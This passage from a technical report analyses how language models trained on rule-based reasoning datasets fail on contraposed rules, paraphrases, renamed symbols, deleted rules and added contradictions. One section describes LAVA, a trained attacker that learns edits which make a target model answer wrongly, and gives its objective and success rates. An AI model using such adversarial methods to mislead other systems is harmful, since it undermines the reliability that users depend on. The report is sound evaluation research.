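The published scores by label are on this same scale. For every model and training set, the average over the three labels is within 0.01 of the overall contrapositive score (own calculation). The scores can therefore be used to estimate how many of the rewritten problems a model solved. The next table gives these estimates for contrapositives after training on All. The estimates assume that the two models solved every base problem, as they very nearly did on held-out problems.

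| Correct answer | RoBERTa-Large, score | Contraposed problems solved (%) | T5-Large, score | Contraposed problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.75 | 25 | 0.72 | 16 |
| False | 0.73 | 19 | 0.73 | 19 |
| Unknown | 0.90 | 70 | 0.85 | 55 |

A model's true share of solved rewrites could be up to two percentage points higher for each percentage point of base problems it missed. This matters for T5-3B, which solved about 93% of the base problems in the contrast sets. Its scores of 0.69 on True items and 0.70 on False items imply that it solved at most about a quarter of the contraposed versions.

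Sanyal and colleagues describe the result as a drop of approximately 20% from the in-distribution score, but on contraposed problems with a definite answer, accuracy seems to have fallen from nearly 100% to about 20%. The models may not have used a contrapositive even on the problems they got right. The published algorithm picks the statement from all the sentences in the theory, including the given facts, and rewriting the rules doesn't affect those facts. If about a fifth of the True and False statements were of this kind, the models could have failed every problem that needed a rewritten rule.

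The floor also helps resolve a conflict in the paper. Sanyal and colleagues' comparison of model sizes gives RoBERTa-Large a contrapositive score of 0.40 after training on All, and the average beside it uses that figure. Their comparison of training sets and their control study both give 0.79. The 0.79 matches the scores by label, while 0.40 would be impossible for a model that solved nearly all the base problems. The 0.40 is close to 0.37, the score that the formula implies for the contraposed problems alone, so it may come from an evaluation that left out the base problems.

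In the appendix, Sanyal and colleagues say the equivalence sets are generally easier than the contrast sets. The scores can't support this comparison, because a model that repeated the correct base answer after every edit would score 1.00 on all three equivalence sets but at most 0.26 on the contrast sets. The contrapositive scores are low only because the models changed answers that should have stayed the same.

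### What the merged rules test

The scores on merged rules are high, but even 0.98 is no evidence that a model understands "or", because these sets require little logic. None of their items has the answer Unknown, so a model can ignore the rule's condition and compare only the signs of the statement and the conclusion, as in the control study without that label.

Results from the earlier version of the paper confirm that a model could solve these items without training on "and" or "or". A RoBERTa-Large trained on "not" but neither of the other operators scored 1.00 on both merged sets. Another, trained on theories with no operators, solved every True item and no False item on both sets, scoring about 0.5. Its training had contained no False answers, so it had apparently never learned to give one.

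In the final version, training on compound conditions seems to have helped RoBERTa-Large, whose same-conclusion score rose from 0.74 to at least 0.94. T5-Large scored at least 0.96 with or without it. The published algorithm writes only one rule for each conclusion, so the training data may have contained no theory in which two rules share a conclusion. RoBERTa-Large could have lost points on the unmerged base problem as well as on the merged one, and the formula for w is unreliable here.

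Most models did worse on the same-condition merges than on the same-conclusion ones. Sanyal and colleagues take this as further evidence that "and" is harder than "or", because every part of an "and" has to hold. That explanation fits an "and" in a rule's condition, but the same-condition merges put the "and" in the conclusion, where it adds no requirement. If Charlie is tall, the rule "If Charlie is tall, then Erin is kind and Gary is round" gives two facts, and either can be used alone.

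Unfamiliarity with merged conclusions is at least as likely a cause. The published algorithm gives every rule a single sentence as its conclusion, although the paper's description of the dataset includes an example with two. A merged conclusion can also combine a positive and a negative statement, as in "Erin is kind and Gary is not round". A model that matches statements to conclusions then has to attach the "not" to the correct half.

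Larger models did worse on this set, though they had done better on the contrast sets. T5-Large scored 0.93, T5-3B 0.83 and T5-11B 0.76. The two larger models also scored lower on held-out problems, so weaker fine-tuning may explain part of the decline.

### Using a rule backwards

Applying a rule in its usual direction is called modus ponens: from "if p then q" and p, infer q. Contraposed theories call for modus tollens: from "if p then q" and "not q", infer "not p". Contraposing both rules in the longer theory about Charlie, Erin and Gary gives:

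- Fact: Charlie is tall.
- Rule: If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall.
- Rule: If Gary is not round, then Erin is not kind.
- Statement: Gary is round.

Two steps of modus tollens prove the statement:

1. Charlie is tall, so the conclusion of the first rule is false. Its condition must then be false too, which means that Erin is kind.
2. Erin is kind, so the conclusion of the second rule is false. Its condition must be false too, so Gary is round.

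Forward chaining derives nothing new from this theory.

The training problems seem to contain no inference of this kind. In Sanyal and colleagues' published algorithm, every provable statement above the first layer gets a rule whose condition is already provable, so modus ponens is always enough to prove it. Modus tollens would also need a fact or a derived sentence that denies some rule's conclusion. The algorithm suggests that each basic sentence is either always affirmed or always negated within a theory, in which case no such denial can occur.

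So the training data would give a model no reason to adopt or reject modus tollens, because a reasoner that uses only forward chaining and one that uses full classical logic would both get every training problem right. By Geiger and colleagues' standard, the contrapositive test is therefore unfair to a model that knows only its training data. The models had also learned from ordinary text before fine-tuning, but that evidently did not make them apply modus tollens reliably to these theories.

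### Negation as an explanation

Sanyal and colleagues point out that a contraposed rule has two negations, and they read the low scores as further evidence that the models do not understand "not". This describes what happens to a rule with no negation. But their generator negates each basic sentence half the time, so the typical rule already contains one. For simple rules, contraposition has these effects (own calculation, assuming that the program removes double negations):

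| Original rule | Contrapositive | Negations before and after | Share of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| p → q | not q → not p | 0, 2 | 1/4 |
| p → not q | q → not p | 1, 1 | 1/4 |
| not p → q | not q → p | 1, 1 | 1/4 |
| not p → not q | q → p | 2, 0 | 1/4 |

On average, the rewritten rules have no more negations than the originals, and a quarter of them lose both negations. If the number of negations were the main obstacle, some contrapositives should be easier than their base rules. A breakdown by these four forms would test this directly, but the published results do not include one.

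Sanyal and colleagues' second explanation fits the scores better. Since training on different operators barely changed the results, they conclude that knowing the operators is not enough and that a model also has to understand how they interact with "if". The scores by label support the first half of this conclusion. Across all the training sets, the three models scored between 0.69 and 0.75 on True and False items. Most of the variation came from Unknown items. T5-3B, for example, scored 0.92 on these after training on NOT and 0.76 after training on All.

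### A missing rule or a missing understanding of "if"

A model that fails these problems may have learned enough about "if" for forward chaining but not for modus tollens, or it may not have learned what "if" means at all and rely on matching words.

A perfect forward chainer would fail only the rewrites whose answer depends on a rule. With the three labels equally common, its contrapositive score would be (2/3 + 2/3 + 1)/3, or 0.78. If a fifth of the True and False statements were given as facts, the score would rise to 0.82 (own calculation). In the earlier version of the paper, RoBERTa-Large trained on all three operators also scored 0.82, with 0.73 on True and False items and 1.00 on Unknown ones. It scored 1.00 on both merged sets, as a forward chainer would. One would expect these results from a model that lacked only modus tollens.

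The final results fit less well. The overall scores of 0.72 to 0.80 are close to 0.78, but a forward chainer would never miss an Unknown item, and RoBERTa-Large seems to have missed about 30% of the contraposed ones. It must have answered True or False to these, although the theory implied neither.

The control study without the Unknown label gives stronger evidence of word matching, since RoBERTa-Large scored only 0.72 on contrapositives. If it solved all the base problems, that score means it got only about 16% of the contraposed ones right, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Its accuracy on the contraposed problems could have reached 50% only if it missed at least one base problem in six (own calculation). The model therefore seems to have reversed its correct answer in most families.

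A model that compares signs would do this. In the theory with the fact "Charlie is tall" and the rule "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall", the only mention of Erin's kindness contains "not". The statement "Erin is kind" has no "not", so the model would find a mismatch and answer False, although the correct answer is True. Comparing signs always gives the correct answer on the same-conclusion merges, where the retrained model scored 1.00. But it can't fully explain the model's behavior, because the model also made errors on the two-label contrast sets.

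The human results are a reason not to read too much into a failure of modus tollens alone. Psychologists have long found that people draw this inference less reliably than modus ponens, and the students' 0.81 on contrapositives was their lowest score on any of RobustLR's six sets. If 0.81 is an average over families, they solved about 43% of the contraposed problems. If it is closer to plain accuracy on single problems, half of them contraposed, they solved about 65% (own calculations, assuming 100% and 97% respectively on the base problems). Both estimates are rough because there were only 30 problems. Graduate students in computer science certainly understand "if", so a person can understand the word and still miss many of these inferences.

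The simplest explanation for why the 2022 models failed to find the right answer is that they had not learned modus tollens, which their training never required. This does not explain why they gave reversed answers, or definite answers to problems whose correct answer was Unknown. Those errors suggest that the models also relied on matching words.

A small set of problems could separate the two faults. All three versions use the rule "If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall" (devised here, not part of RobustLR):

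| Fact | Statement | Correct answer | Inference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin is not kind. | Charlie is not tall. | True | Modus ponens |
| None | Charlie is not tall. | Unknown | None |
| Charlie is tall. | Erin is kind. | True | Modus tollens |

A model that fails only the third problem can process the rule, including both negations, but cannot make the backward inference. A model that answers True to the second problem is matching the statement to the rule's conclusion without checking the condition.

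## Paraphrase and changes of vocabulary

Contraposing or merging rules changes their logical form. A paraphrase keeps the form and changes only the wording, while a renaming keeps the sentence pattern and replaces the names and properties. The rule about Charlie and Erin can undergo all three kinds of change:

| Version | English | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall. | tall(Charlie) → kind(Erin) |
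| Paraphrase | Charlie being tall is enough to make Erin a kind person. | tall(Charlie) → kind(Erin) |
| Renaming | George is patient, if Molly is noisy. | noisy(Molly) → patient(George) |
| Logical rewrite | If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall. | not kind(Erin) → not tall(Charlie) |

A model that reads a paraphrase correctly can answer with the same derivation, whereas the contrapositive of a rule calls for a different inference. Renaming words preserves the answer only if the renaming is one-to-one and applied throughout the theory and the statement. If "tall" and "round" both became "noisy", a rule about tall people would also apply to round ones. Swapping in a synonym in only one sentence can break a derivation.

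### Rules reworded by crowdworkers

Clark and colleagues built ParaRules, a dataset of paraphrased theories. They generated 10,000 new theories without negation and grouped the facts about each person, such as "Alan is blue. Alan is rough. Alan is young." Crowdworkers then put each group and each rule into their own words. The facts about Alan might become "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." A program rejected any rewording that left out one of the attributes or added another.

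Clark and colleagues combined the accepted rewordings into about 2,000 new theories with 40,000 questions. The rewordings kept the logical form of every sentence, so forward chaining could still supply the labels. No rewording appears in both the training and the test data.

The table compares a RoBERTa trained only on template problems up to depth 5 with one trained on template problems up to depth 3 plus ParaRules.

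| Depth of question | Templates only (%) | Templates and paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.6 | 98.8 |
| 0 | 85.8 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 25.4 | 90.1 |

The template-only model had scored 100% on depth-0 questions in template English, so even looking up a stated fact became harder when the wording changed. Deeper questions require the model to read more reworded sentences correctly. If it misreads one, it finds no support for the statement and answers False. Most deep questions in RuleTaker's data have the answer True, which would explain why the scores fall so far below 50%.

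The 98.8% score shows that the model learned to read the crowdworkers' sentences, but those sentences may be easier than they look. The rewording keeps every attribute word, so a model can find the facts by picking out these words and ignoring the rest. One theory includes the sentence "Charlie has green teeth and rough skin", and its labels are based on Charlie himself being green. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly follow, but they consider such tolerance desirable. In the same theory, the last attribute in each of the four rules is the conclusion, as in "A kind person will certainly be young", so word order alone would be enough to tell conditions from conclusions.

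ParaRules also contains no "not" and no "or". A model that ignores "not" in conditions would lose nothing on it, so a high score shows coverage of wording and leaves those operators untested. To test an operator, one would have to edit the rule after paraphrasing it, for example to "A kind person who is also round will certainly be young". If a model handled the paraphrase but still applied the edited rule to someone who was only kind, unfamiliar wording would be an unlikely explanation. (This test was devised here.)

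Crowdworkers are expensive, and a later dataset, PARARULE Plus, gets its variety from a program instead. *AbductionRules* (2022) describes how the generator rephrases every rule with one of several templates, which gives far more problems but less varied language. The rephrasing left a much simpler shortcut in the questions. *Reasoning Bias of Next Token Prediction Training* (2025) reports that the questions with the answer True all had the form "A is B?" and those with the answer False all had the form "A is not B?". A model could therefore answer without using the rules, and models trained in two different ways easily reached 100%.

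### New names and attributes

The training theories use a tiny vocabulary. The appendix to the RuleTaker paper lists eight people's names, ten animals and 14 attributes for people. In *FaiRR*, Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022) tested whether models trained on such theories still worked with other words. They took ProofWriter's depth-3 theories and made five versions of each, replacing every subject with a new one such as "Paul" or "the teacher". A second set replaced the attributes with words such as "soft" or "maroon", and a third replaced both.

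They compared two systems trained on the same problems. One was the step-by-step version of ProofWriter, here a T5-Large, which reads the whole theory at every step. The other was their own system, FaiRR, which divides each step among three models:

1. A RoBERTa-Large reads the statement, the facts and the rules, and selects one rule or decides to stop.
2. A second RoBERTa-Large reads the statement, the selected rule and the facts, and selects the facts that the rule needs.
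3. A T5-Large reads only the selected rule and facts and writes the conclusion, which then joins the facts.

After the last step, a simple program looks for the statement or its negation among the facts and answers Unknown if it finds neither.

| Test set | ProofWriter (%) | FaiRR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 99.8 | 99.2 |
| New subjects | 89.6 | 96.8 |
| New attributes | 97.8 | 96.7 |
| New subjects and attributes | 94.8 | 95.4 |

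ProofWriter's accuracy fell by about 10 points overall with new subjects. Many of the questions don't need a rule, and the drop was larger on those that do. ProofWriter still scored 99.9% at depth 0 and 98.9% where the statement could be neither proved nor refuted. At depths 1, 2 and 3, it scored 79.1%, 76.6% and 72.7%, compared with 96.0%, 93.4% and 89.8% for FaiRR.

The paper's consistency measure is the share of renamed versions on which a system makes the same prediction as on the original, whether or not that prediction is right. With new subjects, consistency was 87.6% for ProofWriter and 96.4% for FaiRR.

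In one example, ProofWriter correctly wrote "Chris is quiet" when given only "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue". When "Steve is blue" was added, it cited the same rule and the same fact about Chris but wrote "Dave is quiet". It had found the right sentences but filled in a name that is common in the training data and appears nowhere in the theory.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute FaiRR's advantage to the restricted input of each module. The error about Dave supports this, since ProofWriter got the inference right when given only the sentences it needed. FaiRR's first two modules also select sentences by position and never output names, so only the third can substitute a word from training, and its input contains little besides the words it should copy.

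Retraining one module at a time on theories with new subjects also suggests that the third module is the main source of error. Retraining it alone raised FaiRR's score on new subjects from 96.8% to 98.5%, while retraining only the rule selector gave 97.3% and retraining only the fact selector gave 96.7%. These gains show that FaiRR can learn additional words, but not that it can handle any word, because the replacements in training and testing came from the same short lists.

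However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate modules. FaiRR also reads the statement before each selection and derives mostly relevant facts, while ProofWriter derives everything it can and so has more chances to write a wrong name. A drawback of FaiRR's design is that it often stopped before deriving everything it needed. Stopping early accounted for 80% of a sample of its errors, and with new attributes FaiRR scored 89.5% at depth 3, below ProofWriter's 93.9%.

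FaiRR's separate modules gave it no clear advantage over ProofWriter on unfamiliar sentence patterns. Without training on paraphrases, ProofWriter scored 62.1% on ParaRules and FaiRR did about as well. After training on paraphrases, FaiRR scored 98.7%, and a much larger version of ProofWriter scored 99.1%. Each module still has to process the sentences it receives, so dividing the work doesn't remove the need to learn new wording.

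### Interchangeable symbols

In logic, the names of people and properties are interchangeable, and a consistent renaming changes nothing else. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, state this as a condition on a model M. Let f be a one-to-one renaming that leaves words such as "if" and "not" alone. For every input x, the model should satisfy:

M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

The renaming f doesn't change an output of True, False or Unknown, so the model must give the same answer before and after it. A single failure is enough to show that a model doesn't meet this condition, so ProofWriter's errors on new subjects show that it had not learned to treat names as interchangeable symbols. Success on a few dozen new words is only weak evidence that a model has learned to do this.

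Replacing both subjects and attributes lowered ProofWriter's score less than replacing subjects alone. If unfamiliar words were the only problem, adding more of them should have lowered the score further. Perhaps familiar attributes made ProofWriter more likely to fall back on whole sentences from training, such as "Dave is quiet", though the published experiments do not test this.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of failure in a simpler setting in *To See the Unseen*. They trained small transformers from scratch on rule problems with arbitrary symbols in place of English words, and had them write out each step of forward chaining. They used between 150 and 9,600 symbols in training and kept 100 more for testing. All the models did well with familiar symbols, but an ordinary transformer failed even when only the symbol in the question was new. It either left the symbol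 out of its reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one, much as ProofWriter wrote "Dave" for "Chris".

Lazić and colleagues identify two causes. During training, the model learns never to write symbols that don't occur there. The vectors that represent those symbols also become nearly identical, so the model can hardly tell one from another. Let Wᵢ and Wⱼ be the output vectors of two unused symbols, and Wᵢ′ and Wⱼ′ the same vectors after one training step. Under ordinary gradient descent:

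‖Wⱼ′ − Wᵢ′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) ‖Wⱼ − Wᵢ‖

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay (which pulls weights toward zero), r is the maximum length of the network's final internal vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either symbol on any training example. As the model learns that neither symbol occurs, p approaches zero. Once r²p falls below λ, the factor in brackets is below 1 and the two vectors move closer at every step.

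The remedies address the two causes. Lazić and colleagues added a component that copies symbols directly from the input, which helped with one new symbol if the training symbols were varied enough. It failed when every symbol was new because the copied vectors were almost the same. Keeping all the vectors fixed at their random starting values prevented this, and the models then generalized to new symbols, most accurately with the copying component.

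The collapse probably doesn't explain ProofWriter's errors, because T5 was pretrained on ordinary text that included names like Chris and Steve. The first cause may apply, since fine-tuning repeatedly trained the model to write a few other names.

Işık and Li instead build the condition into the network. Their model makes one copy of the input for each symbol, marking that symbol and replacing all the others with the same placeholder. The network processes every copy with the same weights and averages across them to share information. Renaming the symbols only reorders the copies, so the model always meets the condition. They tested it on logical formulas. English words are harder to treat this way, because their meanings sometimes matter.

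A little evidence suggests that recent general-purpose models can handle arbitrary names. In *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark where models must find a logical formula that fits some data, a pilot test renamed every symbol in 30 problems using invented words such as "Blorp". Gemini 3 went from 12 correct answers to 10 and GPT-5.2 from 20 to 22, changes that could easily be due to chance.

### Several words for one property

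Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, paraphrased 500 ProofWriter problems in a more demanding way than ParaRules. They took expressions that occur more than once in a problem and reworded them differently in different places. For example, one sentence might describe Charlie as smart while a rule refers to intelligent people. They took synonyms and short paraphrases from existing dictionaries, used a language model for larger changes, and discarded sentences whose meaning seemed to have changed.

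The models in this test translated each problem into logical formulas, and a theorem prover, Prover9, worked out the answer. The last column shows the results when the models also kept a table of which expressions meant the same thing.

| Model | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Reworded, with table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 94.2 | 48.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.2 | 53.0 | 87.2 |
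| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 83.0 | 55.1 | 72.7 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have since appeared. They mainly failed by giving one property several symbols. If the translation contains smart(Charlie) and a rule about intelligent(x), the prover cannot connect them. GPT-4 averaged 0.01 extra symbols per concept on the original problems and 0.30 on the reworded ones. Telling the models to use symbols consistently, with examples, made no significant difference, but keeping an explicit table recovered most of GPT-4's loss.

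The rewording did not make the problems much harder for people. Across the five datasets that Li and colleagues reworded, people answered 196 of 200 original questions correctly and 188 of 200 reworded ones.

The type of rewording also mattered. In a preliminary test with at most two changes per problem, GPT-4 lost an average of about 27 points when pronouns or descriptions replaced names and 22 when synonyms replaced words. It lost about 11 points when sentence structure changed, such as from active to passive, while the newer models in Gu and Chen's test were 94% to 99.7% consistent on passive rewrites.

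Prover9 made all the inferences, so the low scores are not evidence of faulty logic. The scores also depend on whether synonyms count as the same property. Li and colleagues treat "smart" and "intelligent" as one property, while Gaskell and colleagues' solver treats them as unrelated, so a translator that kept the two words apart would be wrong in the first test and right in the second.

Renaming and synonym tests therefore measure different abilities. A model that treviews every word as an arbitrary symbol would pass any consistent renaming but fail whenever a theory uses two words for one property. A model that relies on familiar meanings might connect "smart" with "intelligent" but go wrong when a theory combines words in unexpected ways. To pass both tests, a model has to recognize synonyms without using anything else it knows about the words, and the prompt has to make clear whether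 synonyms count as the same property.

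## Deleted rules, contradictions and edits found by a trained attacker

RobustLR's edits follow a fixed plan, regardless of the tested model's answers. LAVA, the attack framework that Gaskell and colleagues published in 2022, uses a second neural network that learns which edits to make from the tested model's mistakes. Other researchers have deleted rules, added contradictions, or withdrawn a fact partway through a conversation. In most of these tests, the model has to detect that a conclusion has lost its support.

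### How LAVA chooses its edits

LAVA can edit a RuleTaker problem in three ways:

- It can negate the statement.
- It can delete sentences from the theory.
- It can replace a fact with a rule that concludes it. The rule's conditions are other facts from the theory, picked at random.

The attacker is itself a transformer that reads the statement and the theory. For each sentence in the theory, it computes one probability of deleting the sentence and one of replacing it. It also computes a single probability of negating the statement, so a theory of N sentences has 2N + 1 probabilities. The attacker uses each probability to decide at random whether to make that edit. Fixed templates carry out the edits, which keeps the English grammatical, and a solver then works out the correct answer to the edited problem.

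To keep the edited theories close to the originals, Gaskell and colleagues allowed at most three deletions and three replacements per problem.

The attacker's reward is the target's error. Let q be the statement and c the theory, and let q′ and c′ be their edited versions. If ŷ is the wrong answer to the edited problem, judged by the solver's new label, training maximizes:

L = Σ p_A(q′, c′ | q, c) × log p_V(ŷ | q′, c′)

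The sum runs over all possible edited versions. The first factor is the probability that the attacker produces a version, and the second is the logarithm of the probability that the target assigns to the wrong answer on that version. If the target assigns the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 on one version and 0.01 on another, the logarithms are about −0.1 and −4.6, so the attacker gains by producing the first version more often.

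The attacker samples edits because there are far too many versions to check them all. It compares each result with a running average and makes the edits that did better than average more likely. It needs only the target's output probabilities, so the same method works on any text classifier with two labels.

### How often the attacks succeed

The main target was a RoBERTa-Large model that answered 99.3% of RuleTaker's test questions correctly. When LAVA made one attempt per problem, the model answered 28.6% of the edited problems wrongly.

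| Attack on RoBERTa-Large | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| LAVA with all three edits | 28.6 |
| LAVA without negating the statement | 25.1 |
| LAVA without replacing facts | 10.9 |
| LAVA without deleting sentences | 10.0 |
| Edits favoring sentences that share words with the statement | 12.1 |
| Random edits | 10.4 |

The random edits are a better guide than LAVA's to how common the errors are, since nobody chose them to make the target fail. They changed about as much of each theory as LAVA's did, and the target got about one in ten of the edited problems wrong, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the originals. LAVA's edits caused errors more often, which shows that the errors follow a pattern another model can learn.

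Deletions and replacements are much more effective together than apart, probably because LAVA can then turn a fact into a rule and delete the facts that the rule needs.

LAVA succeeded on about half of the problems when it made 16 attempts at each and kept the best (the paper gives both 47% and 49%). If every attempt had an independent 28.6% chance of success, 16 attempts would succeed on more than 99% of problems (own calculation). The weaknesses are therefore concentrated in certain problems.

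One reason is the length of the proof, counted in sentences:

| Sentences in the proof | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 30.0 |
| 3 or more | 47.4 |

If a statement matches no fact and no rule's conclusion, it is false by default and its proof has length zero. None of LAVA's edits can create a match, and the target model never failed on these problems, which make up a fifth of the test set. On the rest, LAVA's average success rate was about 36% (own calculation).

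Gaskell and colleagues attribute the rise to problems with longer proofs being harder. But a longer proof also gives the attacker more sentences whose removal would change the answer, so the rise doesn't by itself show that the target reasons worse over longer proofs.

Most of LAVA's successful attacks also worked on other models. Of those that fooled RoBERTa-Large, 84.4% also fooled the smaller RoBERTa-Base, and 80.2% of those developed against RoBERTa-Base also fooled RoBERTa-Large. The transfer rates from large to base were lower for the word-level attacks TextFooler (64.6%) and HotFlip (55.1%). LAVA had therefore found weaknesses that the models shared. However, the models belonged to the same family and were trained on the same data, so these results don't show that other kinds of model would have the same weaknesses.

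### Two recurrent errors

Gaskell and colleagues read through the successful attacks and found two common errors, though they don't report how often each occurred.

The target often answered True when the statement appeared only in a rule's condition. In the theory about Charlie and Erin, this would mean accepting "Charlie is tall" because of the rule "Erin is kind, if Charlie is tall", even after an edit had deleted the fact. The toy reasoner that came close to T5-Large's scores on RobustLR would not make this mistake, because it accepts only given facts and the conclusions of rules.

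The target also tended to keep its answer when LAVA deleted a fact at the far end of a long proof. In the longer theory about Charlie, Erin and Gary, a model with this fault would still accept "Gary is round" after the fact that Charlie is tall was deleted. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that the target works backward from the statement, finding a rule that concludes it and then looking for support for that rule's condition, but stops before it reaches the facts.

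The attack that turned the fact "Dave is big" into a rule shows how hard it is to tell these errors apart. LAVA started from a theory of 13 sentences, deleted three facts, replaced three others with rules, and changed the statement being tested from "Dave is not big" to "Dave is big". This left nine rules and a single fact, "Fiona is blue", from which no rule can derive anything. The target answered True. "Dave is big" was the conclusion of one rule and part of the condition of another, so the target could have made either error.

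The replacement rules may be part of the problem. The blind spot that Clark and colleagues found on the circuit problems particularly affected rules whose conclusion was about something that was not the subject of any condition. All three replacement rules in the attack on Dave have this form. One, for example, has conditions about Fiona and Charlie but a conclusion about Dave. LAVA must often write rules like this, because it picks the conditions at random from the other facts.

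Much of LAVA's success could therefore come from the gap in the training data that Clark and colleagues had already noticed. This would also help explain why the attacks transferred so well between models trained on the same data. (The connection was inferred for this report, and a count of successful attacks by form of rule would test it.)

The gap can't explain every error, though. Clark and colleagues' deletion test left the remaining rules as the generator had written them, and their model also kept some unsupported answers there.

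Gaskell and colleagues also saw the target confuse "if someone is happy then they like John" with rules such as "if someone is happy then Anne likes John". LAVA can't write general rules, so its success rate doesn't reflect this weakness. Gaskell and colleagues conclude that the target uses shortcuts but that these play a minor role, since otherwise it would have failed more often. The problems that withstood 16 attempts support this view, but only for the three kinds of edit that LAVA could make.

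### Deleting a rule or adding a contradiction

In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao and colleagues use planned edits and report a much more complete failure. Their example of a base theory has one fact and six rules:

- Fact: Anne is green or blue.
- If someone is green then they are cold.
- If someone is blue then they are cold.
- If someone is cold then they are rough.
- If someone is rough then they are young.
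- If someone is young then they are cold.
- If someone is young then they are nice.

The four statements are that Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. All of them are True. Anne must be cold whichever color she is, and the other three follow in turn.

The rule from young to cold is redundant because Anne is already known to be cold, so deleting it changes no answer. Deleting an essential rule, such as the one from cold to rough, breaks the chain of inference. Only "Anne is cold" still follows, and the other three statements become False under the closed-world assumption. In a third edit, Bao and colleagues add a fact that contradicts the rest of the theory, such as "Anne is not cold or not nice".

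They tested BERT and two small text-generating models, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, after ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns of the table give the scores of a policy that answers True to everything. (These were calculated for this report on the assumption that every theory has the same structure as the example and that the deleted essential rule is the one from cold to rough.)

| Version of the theory | BERT | Qwen2 | TinyLlama | Always True, all four answers must be right | Always True, each answer counted separately |
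|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundant rule deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Essential rule deleted | 0.295 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Contradiction added | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Bao and colleagues call this pattern "logic inertia", a tendency to keep following a learned line of deduction even when its premises no longer hold. But the scores depend heavily on how they built and scored the test.

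In the paper, exact match counts a theory as correct only if the model answers every question about it correctly. A model can therefore score 0.00 even if it correctly answers three of the four questions about every theory.

However, the published figures look more like shares of individual questions. Some scores in the same set of results, such as 0.9925, are multiples of 1/400 but not of 1/100. The benchmark has 100 base theories, and four questions about each would make 400. If each question was scored separately, always answering True would produce every score in the table except BERT's 0.295.

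All the problems share one theory structure, with different names and properties and some variation in the rules. Bao and colleagues argue that this variation prevents simple memorization. But if the other base theories resemble the printed example, the correct answer to every unedited question is True. A model fine-tuned only on such problems would not need to read the rules and would see no False answers. We then could not tell from its perfect scores after a redundant deletion whether it knew that the rule was redundant.

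The same doubt applies to their logical rewrites. All three models scored 1.00 on contrapositives, the hardest rewrites in RobustLR, but a model that always answered True would also score 1.00. When Bao and colleagues combined two to five rewrites in the same theory, Qwen2's score fell to 0.645, so it did not always answer True.

The benchmark labels every statement False once the theory contradicts itself. This is a convention; in classical logic, every statement would follow from a contradiction. As alternatives, Bao and colleagues mention giving some rules priority over others and continuing to reason despite the contradiction. In the example, the added fact has no bearing on whether Anne is rough, so a person who kept reasoning could sensibly answer True.

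A model can't work out this convention from consistent theories. The score of 0.00 shows that the models did not follow it, but a model that noticed the contradiction and handled it differently could also have scored 0.00. Allowing an answer such as "The theory is inconsistent" would test whether a model notices a contradiction separately from whether it knows the convention.

Clark and colleagues' deletion test is better evidence about missing support, because always answering True would not have worked on their balanced training data. Their model scored 81%, which suggests that a trained model can often detect a missing sentence.

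### Withdrawing support during a conversation

The models that LAVA attacks see only the edited problem, so researchers must compare two separate runs to say that a model "keeps" its answer. A conversational model can see both the original theory and its own first answer, which might influence the second.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tested this situation on four small models without fine-tuning. In each episode, a model judges a statement against a theory, then judges it again after one edit to the theory. The edit adds support for the statement, adds a fact against it, removes support, or adds something irrelevant. The problems come from ProofWriter and FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in more natural English. Dhanda built 100 episodes but, with only CPUs available, ran 30 on two models and 20 on the other two.

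| Model | Episodes | First answer correct (%) | Second answer correct (%) | Outdated answer kept (%) | "Uncertain" as second answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

The fifth column covers only episodes in which the first answer was right and the edit should have changed it. Qwen3-1.7B always answered correctly after an edit that added support, but never after one that removed support or added a fact against the statement. On the ProofWriter episodes where the edit removed support, Qwen3-4B got none right and Phi-4-mini got two thirds.

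These samples are too small for precise comparisons. With 20 episodes, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 11 points. Phi-4-mini's result was two thirds, so the number of ProofWriter removals in its set was a multiple of three, possibly only three (own calculations).

As in RobustLR, the label is also a problem, because the correct answer after support is removed is always "Uncertain". Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B never gave that as a second answer in any episode, so they failed every removal. Qwen3-0.6B always gave it, so it got every removal right without needing to detect what had changed. The removals alone therefore can't show whether the two larger Qwen models were keeping their earlier answers or avoiding "Uncertain". Avoiding that label is less likely to explain Qwen3-1.7B's failures after contrary facts, if the correct answer there was False.

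A much larger experiment by Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found that models often make the opposite mistake and give up answers that are still justified. For example, suppose a theory includes the facts that Charlie is tall and Gary is round, and rules by which either fact alone makes Erin kind. If someone withdraws the fact about Charlie, Erin is still kind because Gary is round. Clark and colleagues grouped such cases with the irrelevant deletions in their deletion test and didn't report them separately.

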